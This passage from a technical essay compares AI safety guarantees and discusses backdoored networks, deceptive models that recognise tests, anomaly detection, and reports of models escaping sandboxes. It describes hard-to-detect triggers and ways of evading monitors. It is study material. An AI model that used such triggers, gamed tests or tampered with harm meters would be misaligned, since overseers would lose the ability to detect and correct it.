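This works poorly for very rare failures. Suppose a million samples contain no failures. An honest explanation that predicts a failure rate of one in ten million leaves about 0.14 bits of surprise, and a selective one that predicts one in a billion leaves about 0.001. The difference is hardly enough to distinguish them, and the selective one scores slightly better. ARC's reply mentions a second option of explaining the model's general performance first, then adjusting the explanation to concentrate on rare cases. ARC was also considering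 measures other than surprise.

Even if everyone is honest, training could favor models whose risk is underestimated, just as a selective developer could. The Alignment Research Center plans to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate models that each fail once in 1,000 uses, and an estimator gets 999 of them right but gives a rate of one in a billion for the last. A developer who keeps the model with the lowest estimate will keep the one the estimator got wrong, so the estimator's 99.9% accuracy does not help. Choosing the model with the best proved bound avoids this problem, because a valid bound is still true after the choice.

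ARC says the estimator must therefore be "adversarially robust", meaning accurate even when something is searching for its mistakes, and not only on average. The need for this robustness seems to be the strongest argument for proof, and ARC has no estimator with this property for trained networks.

### Backdoors in a finished network

Cryptography limits what either side can learn from a finished network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors, considers a customer who pays someone to train a classifier. The trainer plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer by altering an input very slightly.

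One way to build a backdoor uses digital signatures, which are also used to verify where software updates come from. The trainer adds a component that checks whether certain details of the input form a valid signature and, if so, changes the answer. For anyone without the signing key, finding an input that triggers the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature, so no feasible amount of testing would find one. An inspector who read the weights might still notice the extra component.

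Their other construction also hides the backdoor from people who inspect the network. It applies to a simple type of network with a random first layer and a trained last layer. The trainer draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern, then trains the last layer in the normal way. Someone with all the weights and training data can't distinguish this network from one without a backdoor, unless they can solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

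It follows that even if short proofs exist that the honest networks of this type have no such backdoor, no efficient program can routinely find them from the weights alone. Such a program could never find a proof for a backdoored network, since the claim would be false. Running it would therefore reveal which networks have backdoors, and the result rules that out.

Heuristic estimates do no better, because an efficient estimator must give practically the same answers for honest and backdoored networks. If it reassures people about honest networks, it also reassures them about backdoored ones. Its estimate for random inputs may be right, because almost none of them contain a valid trigger, but it would be badly wrong for inputs that the key holder chooses.

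Program obfuscation extends the problem to software in general. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but reveals as little as possible about how it works. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and co-authors study a game in which an attacker changes a program's behaviour on one randomly chosen trigger and almost nowhere else. A defender then sees the program and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. If strong obfuscation is possible, no efficient defender can win for programs in general. Defenders can win for simpler classes of program, including all those that are efficiently learnable from examples.

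ARC proposes building the explanation while the network trains. For Goldwasser and co-authors' second construction, the explanation would have to start before the trainer draws the first random number, because the trainer tampers only with the random numbers and does everything afterwards honestly.

A customer could insist, for example, that the trainer take those numbers from the digits of π. Cryptographers do this to show that they haven't chosen a constant for its hidden properties. Using π would convince nearly everyone, but the reasoning is heuristic, because nobody has proved that its digits don't happen to contain a backdoor. This case favors the heuristic approach, since it can justify a precaution that people rightly trust.

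The answer helps a developer who controls the whole training process, but not a company that downloads a finished model or a regulator who receives only the weights and a record that the developer could have forged. It could also apply to proofs as well as heuristic explanations, since a training process could record facts that make a later proof easier to find. These results concern backdoors that people plant on purpose, and they don't show that ordinary training ever produces failures that are as hard to detect.

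### Results that would move each side

Sceptics of proof should change their minds if someone trained a language model to be easier to prove things about, with little loss of ability, and proved a tight bound on its behaviour over a broad set of inputs. A small model would be enough if the proof's length grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The sceptics' case would be stronger if a theorem showed that ordinary training tends to produce networks without short proofs of their behaviour, or if strong provers kept failing on small networks after serious attempts.

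ARC's *AlgZoo* is a suitable collection of networks to try. Its models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple algorithmic tasks, but they are still hard to understand completely. If neither side can handle these, it is premature to argue about models with a trillion parameters. If an AlgZoo model did something that would be very unlikely by chance, and every attempt to explain it failed, that would be especially damaging to ARC's program, which is based on the assumption that such behaviour always has a reason.

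Advocates of proof should be more willing to accept heuristic estimates if those estimates passed an adversarial test. One group could train 200 networks and plant in half of them a failure that occurs on about one in a billion inputs, using a method that the estimator's builders don't know. The builders would follow the training of every network and then say which ones fail. Sampling would be almost useless for finding such rare failures, so good results would have to come from understanding the networks.

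By the 3/n rule, even catching all 100 planted failures would show only that the estimator misses at most about 3% of failures of that kind. An attacker who can keep trying new kinds of failure would need to find just one that the estimator misses, and only a proof, or a theorem about the estimator itself, could rule out such a failure.

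## Failures that arise inside the trained network

A developer chooses how training scores a network, but not the rules the network learns to score well. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) examines the case where the network is itself an optimizer, searching for outputs that serve some objective. That objective may differ from the one the developer trained for, and the paper calls the problem of making the two match "inner alignment".

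Wrongly generalized goals, deceptive alignment and rare catastrophic outputs all arise inside the network. They can overlap, since a deceptive network might cause a catastrophe only when it expects to succeed.

### A goal that fits the training data

Suppose developers train a delivery robot in warehouses where the loading bay always has a green door. Taking packages to the loading bay and taking them to the green door earn the same reward, so training can't distinguish the two goals. If the robot has learned to look for green doors, it will misdeliver every package in a warehouse where the green door leads to the canteen. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists shifts in the inputs among the reasons why a model that does well in training may still act unsafely.

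A regret bound would rule out this failure for an agent that keeps learning. If each misdelivered package adds 1 to the robot's regret, and its expected regret over a million deliveries is at most 1,000, then it misdelivers at most 1,000 packages on average, so it must learn where the loading bay is. But if the developers freeze the robot's weights before deploying it, it can misdeliver all million packages, because the bound applies only while the robot is learning.

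Letting the network keep learning helps only if someone has proved a bound for its training method. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy notes that Q-learning, a classic reinforcement learning method, satisfies a regret bound, but researchers can't prove much about the version that uses deep networks.

A guaranteed safe AI certificate doesn't depend on which goal the robot has learned. A gatekeeper that keeps the robot out of an occupied crossing works just as well if the robot is heading for the canteen instead of the loading bay. But the packages still end up in the wrong place unless the specification also requires them to reach the loading bay.

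Suppose a developer trains a network to pick the largest of four numbers, but uses only lists whose last number is the largest, and the network learns to copy the last number. A compact proof could establish that the network is right on 100% of such lists. The last number is the largest in only about 26% of all 16.8 million possible lists, so no valid proof could establish a higher accuracy across all of them. The proof exposes the wrong rule only if it covers lists whose last number is not the largest. It also needs a formal definition of the right answer, which is easy to give for "the largest number" but not for most of what people ask a chatbot to do.

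An estimator could arrive at 26% without running the network if its explanation includes the fact that the network copies the last number. Someone would still have to ask for an estimate on lists in any order. A developer who asks only about the training distribution gets an accurate estimate of 100% and learns nothing about the problem.

### Networks that recognise tests

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about principles against such behaviour before acting, which reduced its rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduces covert actions.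 The improvement may therefore come partly from the models noticing the tests.

Later that month, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit, the model remarked on being tested. The model may have recognised tests more often than that, since it can do so without mentioning it.

A deceptive model can make tests nearly worthless without recognising every one. Suppose it recognises 99.9% of tests and visibly misbehaves in the rest. Its probability of passing 1,000 tests in a row is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If an honest model always passes, then passing all 1,000 lowers the odds that a model is deceptive by a factor of only about 2.7.

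The agents in Kosoy's theorems don't have hidden goals of this kind. A delegative reinforcement learning agent draws a hypothesis and plans to follow the best policy for it, so it pursues the reward the theorem refers to. But one of its hypotheses could cause trouble if it describes the world correctly for years and then becomes wrong when an error would do the most harm.

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* addresses this possibility in imitation learning, where a learner predicts what a human demonstrator would do. The learner asks for help whenever plausible models of the demonstrator disagree about the probabilities. In a simplified version, the learner has 100 models that each predict a definite action, and one of them is always right. Each request for help eliminates at least one wrong model, so the learner needs at most 99 requests and never acts on a harmful prediction.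 The result limits what a treacherous model can do, but eliminating such models in practice may not be easy, according to the post, and a neural network doesn't keep a list of models to compare.

Byrnes expects that very capable AI systems will also plan their own thinking, for example by deciding which hypotheses to develop. He argues that nobody could prove a regret bound for such a system without first ruling out hidden goals and similar failures directly. If he is right, using the bound to rule them out would be circular.

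A certificate on outputs can limit the harm a deceptive network does without detecting the deception. The gatekeeper keeps the robot out of an occupied crossing even if the robot is trying to hit somebody. It does not protect against harms that the specification or world model leaves out, and these omissions are more dangerous when the network is deceptive. A deceptive robot that plans well could look for shelves to topple onto workers, whereas a clumsy robot might topple one by chance.

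The network might also bypass its official outputs. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* mentions networks that learn row-hammer attacks, which flip bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. A gatekeeper that checks the robot's movement commands would not detect such an attack. The world model has to include the computer on which the network runs to account for these attacks.

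A compact proof can rule out a harm whatever the network's goals are, but only if it covers every input. A bound on average performance isn't enough, because a single exception may be enough for a deceptive network to cause harm, and the cubic proof for the largest-of-four networks allows hundreds of thousands of exceptions. The harm must also be formally defined. For example, the claim that a network never sends the command that switches off the cooling pump is precise enough to prove, unlike the claim that it never manipulates an operator.

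### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Heuristic explanations target deception more directly than the other three approaches, because the estimator doesn't rely on the network behaving similarly in tests and in use. The Alignment Research Center researcher who described its work in June 2026 compares this to breaking a network into pieces that can't conspire. A single neuron can't be deceptive, but analysing neurons one at a time would miss deception that arises from their interactions. The pieces therefore have to be simple and unable to coordinate.

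Mechanistic anomaly detection applies this approach to individual outputs. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces it with the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model has but doesn't output.) Usually the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. It might also arrive at the same picture in a different way, by predicting that a thief will tamper with the cameras.

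Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, sets out the general procedure:

1. Collect a set of inputs D on which the model does exactly what its developers want.
2. Find a heuristic explanation of why the model does so well on D, based on certain features of its internal activity.
3. When the model gets a high score on a new input, use only those features to predict the score.
4. If the features account for the score, accept the output. If they don't, flag it, because the model did well for some other reason.

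This differs from looking for unusual inputs, since a model may handle an ordinary input abnormally or a strange one normally. It also differs from looking for any unusual internal activity. Neyman points out that simple methods of that kind weight every difference in activity equally, even though some differences hardly affect what the model does.

One of ARC's test problems uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Two sensors lie 50 cells apart on a diagonal. In every training example, one glider passes both sensors, so the second detects a live cell 200 steps after the first. On a new input, two different gliders reach the sensors 200 steps apart. The readings are the same as in training, but one glider travelling between the sensors no longer explains them, so the detector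 should flag the input.

Mark Xu, a researcher at the Center, described to Filan how this could work for deception. Suppose a model checks the date, behaves well until day 50 and then tries to kill everyone. Training covers only the first 40 days. A full explanation of the model's good behaviour has to include the fact that the date check always gives the same result. On day 50 the result changes and the explanation fails. The detector can then raise an alarm before anyone knows what the model is about to do, and the developers can take the model offline and retrain it.

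But a detector that flags every new value would also raise an alarm when a harmless model first receives a date from a new year. Xu argues that false alarms are manageable if new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, because after a million clean examples, anything new should turn up only about once in a million inputs.

That is right for any one kind of event but not for all kinds together. If 100,000 harmless kinds of event each occur once in ten million inputs, a million examples will contain only about a tenth of them. The other nine tenths would set off false alarms on about 0.9% of inputs, or 90,000 times a day for a service with ten million daily requests. To avoid this, the detector would have to recognise that most new events require the same kind of reasoning as old ones. Xu hopes it could, much as an algorithm for addition works on numbers it has never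 seen.

Making the explanation more general would reduce false alarms but could also let deception go undetected. David Matolcsi, formerly of the Center, argues in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that a deceptive model may betray people for the same reason it behaved well in training, which is to gain power in the long run. An explanation based on the date check would fail on day 50, but "the model does whatever best serves its long-term goal" would still hold. Nobody has a rule for choosing the level of detail that separates betrayal from harmless novelty, and this seems to be the most serious objection.

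The Center proposes that a detector could recognise tampering in unfamiliar situations by removing parts of the AI's plan and checking whether the predicted pictures from two cameras conflict. If the AI planned to fake both pictures, removing half of its actions could leave only one faked, and the pictures would conflict. If it planned to protect the diamond, the diamond may be gone, but both cameras would show the same empty vault. Matolcsi finds this clever but notes that it would also flag an AI that honestly defends both cameras against a robber, because removing half of the defence lets the robber tamper with one of them.

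ARC often works on an easier case, in which a slow, trusted model can do the same tasks as the fast, untrusted one. An anomaly is then clearly defined as an input on which the fast model gives a different answer from the one the slow model would give. The detector has to identify these inputs without running the slow model. Matolcsi is pessimistic even about this easier case. In chess, the slow model could be a program that examines every possible continuation, and the fast one a strong neural network. The two often choose the same move, but it is hard to see how parts of the network's calculation would correspond to parts of an exhaustive search.

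In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested simpler detectors on language models trained to behave differently in some contexts. Some detectors identified the abnormal cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers think such methods may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use probably requires advances in both detection and evaluation.

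According to the June account from the Alignment Research Center, a working version of mechanistic anomaly detection would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. By the same account, nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone produced serious evidence for it. Its author can't describe how the method would work and doesn't think anyone else at the Center can either, though many colleagues remain optimistic. In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who returned to the Center writes that the Center has clearer and more falsifiable answers to most questions about finding explanations than it had in 2025.

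### Rare catastrophic outputs

A regret bound excludes a rare catastrophe only if a single one would lose more reward than the bound allows, and few catastrophes would unless they stop the flow of reward. A run-time check has a clear advantage here because it examines every output, so it doesn't depend on how often catastrophes occur. The check still has to recognise the catastrophe and use little enough compute to run on every output. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a catastrophe detector that can be used in training but takes too much compute to run on every output afterwards. Blocking an output could also be catastrophic if no safe alternative exists, as when an aircraft needs a steering command immediately.

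A compact proof over all inputs would rule out even a single catastrophic output, if someone could formally define what counts as catastrophic. Such proofs are infeasible for large networks, so ARC wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output instead. To detect such outputs, developers could use a weaker AI that they trust, giving it extra time to examine each action the stronger model proposes and letting it question that model about the action.

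This could expose a deceptive model that passes every test. Even a model that is very good at recognising training will sometimes misjudge its situation and act too early. A benign model hardly ever produces a catastrophic action by chance, because such actions are complicated. If the deceptive model produces one on one in a trillion inputs and the benign model on one in 10²⁰, no feasible amount of testing would reveal the difference, but an estimate of each probability would, even if it were off by a factor of 1,000.

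The estimate has to account for hidden links between parts of the network. In an example from ARC, one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and a later layer computes it again and checks whether the two results agree, which they always do. An estimator that models one layer at a time and can't follow the computation treats the results as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance that they agree.

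The same mistake would make a catastrophe that depends on many such matches look far too unlikely, so ARC thinks an estimator has to consider all the layers together.

Flaws in the detector can also make the comparison unreliable. If the detector has no chance of recognising some catastrophic action, and the deceptive model has learned this, the model can take that action without raising the estimate. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless output in a billion, these errors will mask slips that occur once in a trillion.

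A failure can also depend on which inputs the model receives. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Inputs that look convincingly like 2032 are extremely rare today, but in 2032 nearly every input will look that way. An estimator may be able to detect the tiny probability of abnormal behavior now, so that developers can train the model to reduce it.

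A deceptive model could choose a trigger that is far harder to include in a test. In an example of Christiano's that Matolcsi discusses in the post *Low probability estimation*, the trigger is an input containing the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Testers would have to factor the number themselves before they could include the trigger. A randomly chosen prime of the right length has a probability of around 10⁻³⁰⁵ of being one of the factors, so even a correct estimate of the trigger's probability would be far too small to influence training. ARC hopes to solve this by making the estimate take into account the model's information about its future inputs, but Matolcsi knows of no worked-out proposal.

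Sometimes the missing information is about the world rather than the model. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only if a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. The model's weights may not reveal how often real prompts have all three properties. Matolcsi reports ARC's position that an estimator needs only as much information about such correlations as the model has. This might be enough to catch deliberate betrayal, since the model needs some information about when it will have an opportunity. It would be much less useful against accidental misbehaviour, because the model may have no information about how often people write such prompts.

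So far, experiments favour searching for dangerous inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* compares such searches with methods that extend a probability distribution fitted to the model's internal activity. ARC reports that the second approach did no better than searching on small language models, but notes that searching fails in some theoretical cases. For example, no search could find a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048, though no current estimator could deal with it either.

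The table gives the condition on which each guarantee depends for each failure.

| Failure | Regret bound | Guaranteed safe AI certificate | Compact proof | Heuristic explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongly generalized goal | The deployed agent is the algorithm in the theorem and keeps learning from the intended reward | The specification and world model register the harm that the wrong goal causes | The proof covers inputs on which the goals differ, and the right answer has a formal definition | Somebody supplies a distribution of inputs on which the goals differ |
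| Deceptive alignment | The deployed agent is the algorithm in the theorem, and a true hypothesis stays under consideration | The specification and world model register every harm the network could cause, including through its hardware | The proof covers every input, and the harm has a formal definition | The explanation includes the structure behind the deception, and somebody defines an anomaly precisely |
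| Rare catastrophic outputs | One catastrophe would cost more reward than the bound allows | The check covers every output, recognises the catastrophe and has a safe fallback | The proof covers every input without exception, and the catastrophe has a formal definition | The explanation misses no important link, the detector can recognise the catastrophe, and the chosen inputs give the trigger enough probability |

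## Failures that arise between the system and the world

A network can cause an accident even if it has learned exactly the goal its developers trained it for. The goal may leave out something people care about. The system may also do permanent damage before it has learned enough, or affect things that nobody included in the model.

Suppose an AI agent doses chemicals at a waterworks. Every minute it reads the sensors and sets three pumps. The first adds chlorine, which kills bacteria. The second adds phosphate, which coats the inside of the town's old lead pipes and keeps the lead out of the water. The third adds acid, which makes the chlorine work better but can dissolve the coating. The agent's reward depends only on how few bacteria survive in the water that leaves the works.

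Each program could aim for a precise statement about this agent, and each statement could still be true on the day of an accident.

| Guarantee | Statement about the waterworks | Accident it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regret bound | In every waterworks of a given class, the agent's expected total reward over a million doses is at most 1,000 below that of the best policy | The agent cuts the phosphate to pay for more chlorine, and lead gets into the water |
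| Guaranteed safe AI certificate | Relative to a model of the works and its pipes, the probability that any tap gets too much chlorine is at most one in a million per day | A supplier delivers chlorine solution twice as strong as the model allows |
| Compact proof | For every possible set of sensor readings, the network sets the chlorine pump to at most 5 litres an hour | A technician fits a new pump that delivers 10 litres at the same setting |
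| Heuristic explanation | For readings drawn from last year's distribution, the estimated probability of a dose that a catastrophe detector would flag is one in a trillion | The town switches to a muddy river, and readings that used to be rare arrive every day |

### A misspecified objective

Suppose the waterworks can buy ten units of chemicals a day, c units of chlorine and p = 10 − c units of phosphate, and the value of the water to the town is V = ln c + ln p. Each additional unit of either chemical adds less value than the last, and running out of either is a disaster. The agent's reward is ln c, a proxy that omits the phosphate term and so ignores lead.

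| Chlorine | Phosphate | Reward | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

The same pattern appears with any functions g and h that increase with diminishing returns. Let the reward be g(c) and the true value be V(c) = g(c) + h(B − c), where B is the budget. The reward is highest at c = B, which leaves nothing for h. As c grows, g′(c) falls and h′(B − c) rises, so the slope of V, g′(c) − h′(B − c), decreases. Once V starts to fall, it keeps falling. If h(x) falls without bound as x approaches zero, then V(c) falls without bound as c approaches B.

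A trial run may not reveal the problem. An agent that raises chlorine from two units to five improves both the reward and the true value, so engineers watching it would have good reason to let it continue.

A tighter regret bound makes the outcome worse, because on any day when the agent's reward is within 0.01 of the maximum, it must buy at least 9.9 units of chlorine, which puts the true value at least 3.2 below its maximum.

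The result depends on the shared budget, since more chlorine wouldn't mean less phosphate if phosphate were free. It also depends on the agent maximizing its reward. A specification that the agent can satisfy completely, such as "at least five units of chlorine", gives it no reason to buy a sixth unit, but doesn't make it spend the rest of the budget on phosphate.

### Where the objective comes from

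In Kosoy's program, the AI gets its objective from people, either through an advisor's actions or by inferring preferences from behaviour. Inference is harder when the person is still learning, like a new operator at the waterworks. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models such a person as a learner whose average regret per round tends to zero. A predictor sees the learner's actions but not the rewards.

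In the simplest setting, the predictor can find good actions just by assuming that the learner's latest action is the best one. Its total loss is then at most 1 more than the bound on the learner's own regret. But whatever method the predictor uses to recover the reward function, there is a learner of this type for which the predictor's total error grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

An operator who has settled on five units of phosphate behaves the same whether four would be almost as good or would poison the town. If a delivery fails and the agent has to choose between two doses that the operator never uses, it can't tell from the operator's record which is better.

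People who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about how much they value each option. Suppose an operator picks each dose with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value, and chooses five units 90% of the time, four units 9% and three units 1%. Five units must then be worth ln(90/9) ≈ 2.3 more than four, and ln(90/1) ≈ 4.5 more than three. For people who choose in this way, and whose own estimates of the rewards converge on the truth, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a useful limit on the predictor's errors about the rewards themselves. This result is less useful for a waterworks, which tries not to employ people who choose a dangerous dose one day in a hundred.

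In guaranteed safe AI, the objective comes from a written specification. One line limiting lead at every tap would fix the waterworks' objective, but someone has to think of including it. People can read such a line and object to it, which is much harder with preferences a machine has inferred.

Guarantees about a network also need a definition of harm that applies to the network's outputs. A compact proof bounds the average of f(l, M(x)), where M is the network, l is the right answer and f is a score. A heuristic explanation estimates the average of C(M(x)), where C is a catastrophe detector. These formulas depend on the world only through the distribution of inputs and right answers, and through the function that judges the output. The network's weights don't determine whether the pipes downstream are made of lead. Proving that the network never causes lead poisoning would require a formula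 for which pump settings put lead in the water, and that formula would be a small world model.

How often a network fails also depends on the distribution of its inputs. Suppose the network gets the dose badly wrong only in muddy water. If lake water is muddy in one reading out of 100,000 and river water in one out of ten, switching from the lake to the river makes the failure 10,000 times more common, even though the network's weights are the same.

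The Alignment Research Center proposes using other AI systems to define catastrophe. For example, a developer could combine several copies of GPT-5 into a system that carefully investigates whether the model is doing anything suspicious, and use that system's verdict as C. Such a detector might recognise harms that nobody had listed in advance.

But the Center acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it, though it believes its research can address this problem too. Until it does, if the detector has no information about lead pipes, even an estimate as low as the 10⁻¹⁸ in the example with three independent conditions leaves out lead poisoning.

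A written limit seems the best of these sources for a waterworks, because chemists can measure lead and largely agree on how much is too much. No written list would be complete for an assistant that advises millions of people on everything, so a detector is more useful there.

### An irreversible mistake while learning

More acid might let the works use less chlorine. An agent that tests this by adding acid could dissolve a coating that took years to build up, and lead would reach children before any sensor at the works registered a change. This is a trap, and an agent that delegates to a cautious advisor can avoid it. A certificate would also rule it out if the world model correctly describes how the coating reacts to acid. The problem is hard when there is no such advisor and nobody is sure how the coating will react.

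*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this case by combining a learner with a run-time check. The learner supplies the world model by holding many theories of the world and updating their probabilities as data arrive. The check calculates an upper bound on the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

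The paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, but nobody knows which. A majority could outvote the member who is right. If the committee instead adopts the highest risk that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true risk. But this would make the committee extremely timid, so the method ignores members whose theories have become too improbable.

The bound has three main assumptions:

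1. The true theory is on the learner's list, which may be infinite but must be countable, and has a probability above zero at the start.
2. Harm is a yes-or-no event, and every theory gives it a probability for each proposed action.
3. The learner can calculate the theories' probabilities, given the data, exactly.

The simplest version also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that no two theories predict the same data. Let τ\* be the true theory and D the data. The cautious theory τ̃ is the one with the largest product

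P(τ | D) · P(harm | action, τ, D).

This product is at least as large for the cautious theory τ̃ as for the true theory τ\*. With enough independent data, τ\* almost surely becomes and remains the most probable theory. From then on, τ̃ is no more probable than τ\*, so the risk according to τ̃ must be at least the true risk. The theorem doesn't determine how much data is enough, and a waterworks doesn't produce independent data, because today's coating depends on last month's acid.

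The more general version drops the independence assumption. With probability at least 1 − δ, the probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a stock whose price is 1/P(τ\* | D). The price doesn't rise on average, so nobody can expect to profit from buying the stock. If the price had more than a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, an investor could expect to profit by selling at that point.

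The check ranks the theories by probability. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The combined probability is at most 1, so if α is less than δ · P(τ\*), the true theory stays in the kept set with probability at least 1 − δ. Then

P(harm | action, τ\*, D) ≤ the highest P(harm | action, τ, D) among the kept theories.

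This holds for every action and at every time, including the first day.

Suppose the waterworks agent starts with 1,000 equally likely theories, and the operator wants 99% confidence. Then δ is 0.01 and α must be below 0.00001. After a year of data, one theory with a probability of 0.0001 implies a 30% chance that more acid would ruin the coating, and all the others imply no risk. The average risk over all the theories is 0.00003. The check keeps the pessimistic theory and puts the risk at 0.3, so it blocks the acid.

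The check would keep blocking the acid until evidence made the pessimistic theory much less probable. If only a trial on the town's pipes could provide that evidence, the agent would never get it. A laboratory test on a piece of pipe might show whether the theory is correct.

### Exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on ten slot machines that explode if a payout is too high, so that reward conflicts with safety. Each machine has ten known yes-or-no features. A hidden list determines which features add to a machine's average payout. The agent's theories are the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists. An episode lasts up to 25 rounds and ends early if a machine explodes or the check rejects every machine.

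Each setting ran for 10,000 episodes. With α close to 1, the check rarely rejected an arm and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every arm, so the agent was safe but earned little. At values in between, the check performed much like one that uses the ordinary average over theories.

The true list starts with a probability of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001, and 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005. The values of α that let the agent earn a reasonable reward were therefore too large for the guarantee to apply, and values small enough for it to apply probably let the agent do very little. In practice, the check overestimated the risk more often than the theorem requires. But when α was large, it usually underestimated the risk of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding.

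Even a check that used the true list had many explosions when it allowed any action with a risk of up to 10%. If 25 actions in a row each carry a 10% risk, the probability of an explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. The waterworks agent sets its pumps 525,600 times a year, so a limit of one in a million per decision would still allow a 41% chance of harm within a year.

The agent might also interfere with the evidence of harm. Suppose it learns about lead in the water from a meter. One theory defines harm as lead in the water, and another defines it as a lead reading on the meter. While the meter works, both theories predict the same data, so the data don't favour either. If α is small enough, the check is very likely to keep both theories. It can then block the first attempt to disable the meter, as long as the theory about the water counts tampering as harm. After the meter has failed,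 new data favour the wrong theory, the one about the reading, and the protection may disappear.

Realizability is as implausible here as for other Bayesian learners, since the list must include a correct theory of everything that affects the town's water. Bengio and colleagues also list calculating the probabilities and searching for a cautious theory as open problems. Neural networks might approximate both, but the agent proposing actions could then learn to exploit their errors.

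### LawZero's Scientist AI

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers. It has since secured 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

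In July 2026 LawZero published a safety case for a design called Scientist AI. The design centres on a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. The training data would distinguish "somebody claimed X" from "X", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training would never reward the predictor for the consequences of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates why this matters with a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose, and makes the prediction come true by playing badly.

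Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold, the system withholds it. (The odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, and the log-odds are their logarithm.)

The 2024 check uses the most pessimistic plausible theory, but this predictor is meant to estimate the average over theories. In the acid example, the predictor would estimate the risk at 0.00003. The system might still block the acid, because the threshold applies to the relative increase in risk. If the risk without the acid is one in a million, the acid raises the log-odds by about 3.4.

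The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would raise the risk of a chosen harm too much even with the check in place. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove that

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R.

Randomly initialized predictors are sorted into groups with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

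The proof only takes a weighted average over the groups, so its result depends on the values of R and C. R should be tiny because serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, which hardly any random predictor would produce. C should be small because training never rewards harmful consequences. These arguments are reasonable, but they are not measurements of R or C. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the case as resting on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

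The theorem would give the waterworks only limited protection. It doesn't cover harm from a single accidental error, and one wrong answer about acid might ruin the coating. It also doesn't cover agents that developers build on top of the predictor. And it measures danger by the best conclusions the available data support, so if the data contain nothing about lead pipes, a predictor that ignores them counts as safe.

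Withholding an answer can cause harm, although the check treats it as the cautious choice. If a waterworks stops dosing, bacteria survive and people fall ill. Bengio and colleagues recognise that an agent needs a safe default action for when it withholds an answer. The works could fall back on the doses its operators have used for years, but somebody would have to show separately that those doses are still safe.

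LawZero's immediate goal is to build a tool that attaches to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant.

### Effects outside the modelled boundary

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can model the world well enough, but the other guarantees also cover only part of the world. The waterworks agent's reward measures nothing past the outlet, and a proof about its network covers nothing past the pump settings. An accident can therefore happen outside what a guarantee covers without making the guarantee false.

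Boundaries that developers assumed would hold have already failed. Be Giant reports that frontier models in controlled tests have escaped their sandboxes and hacked into other organizations. One example is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026.

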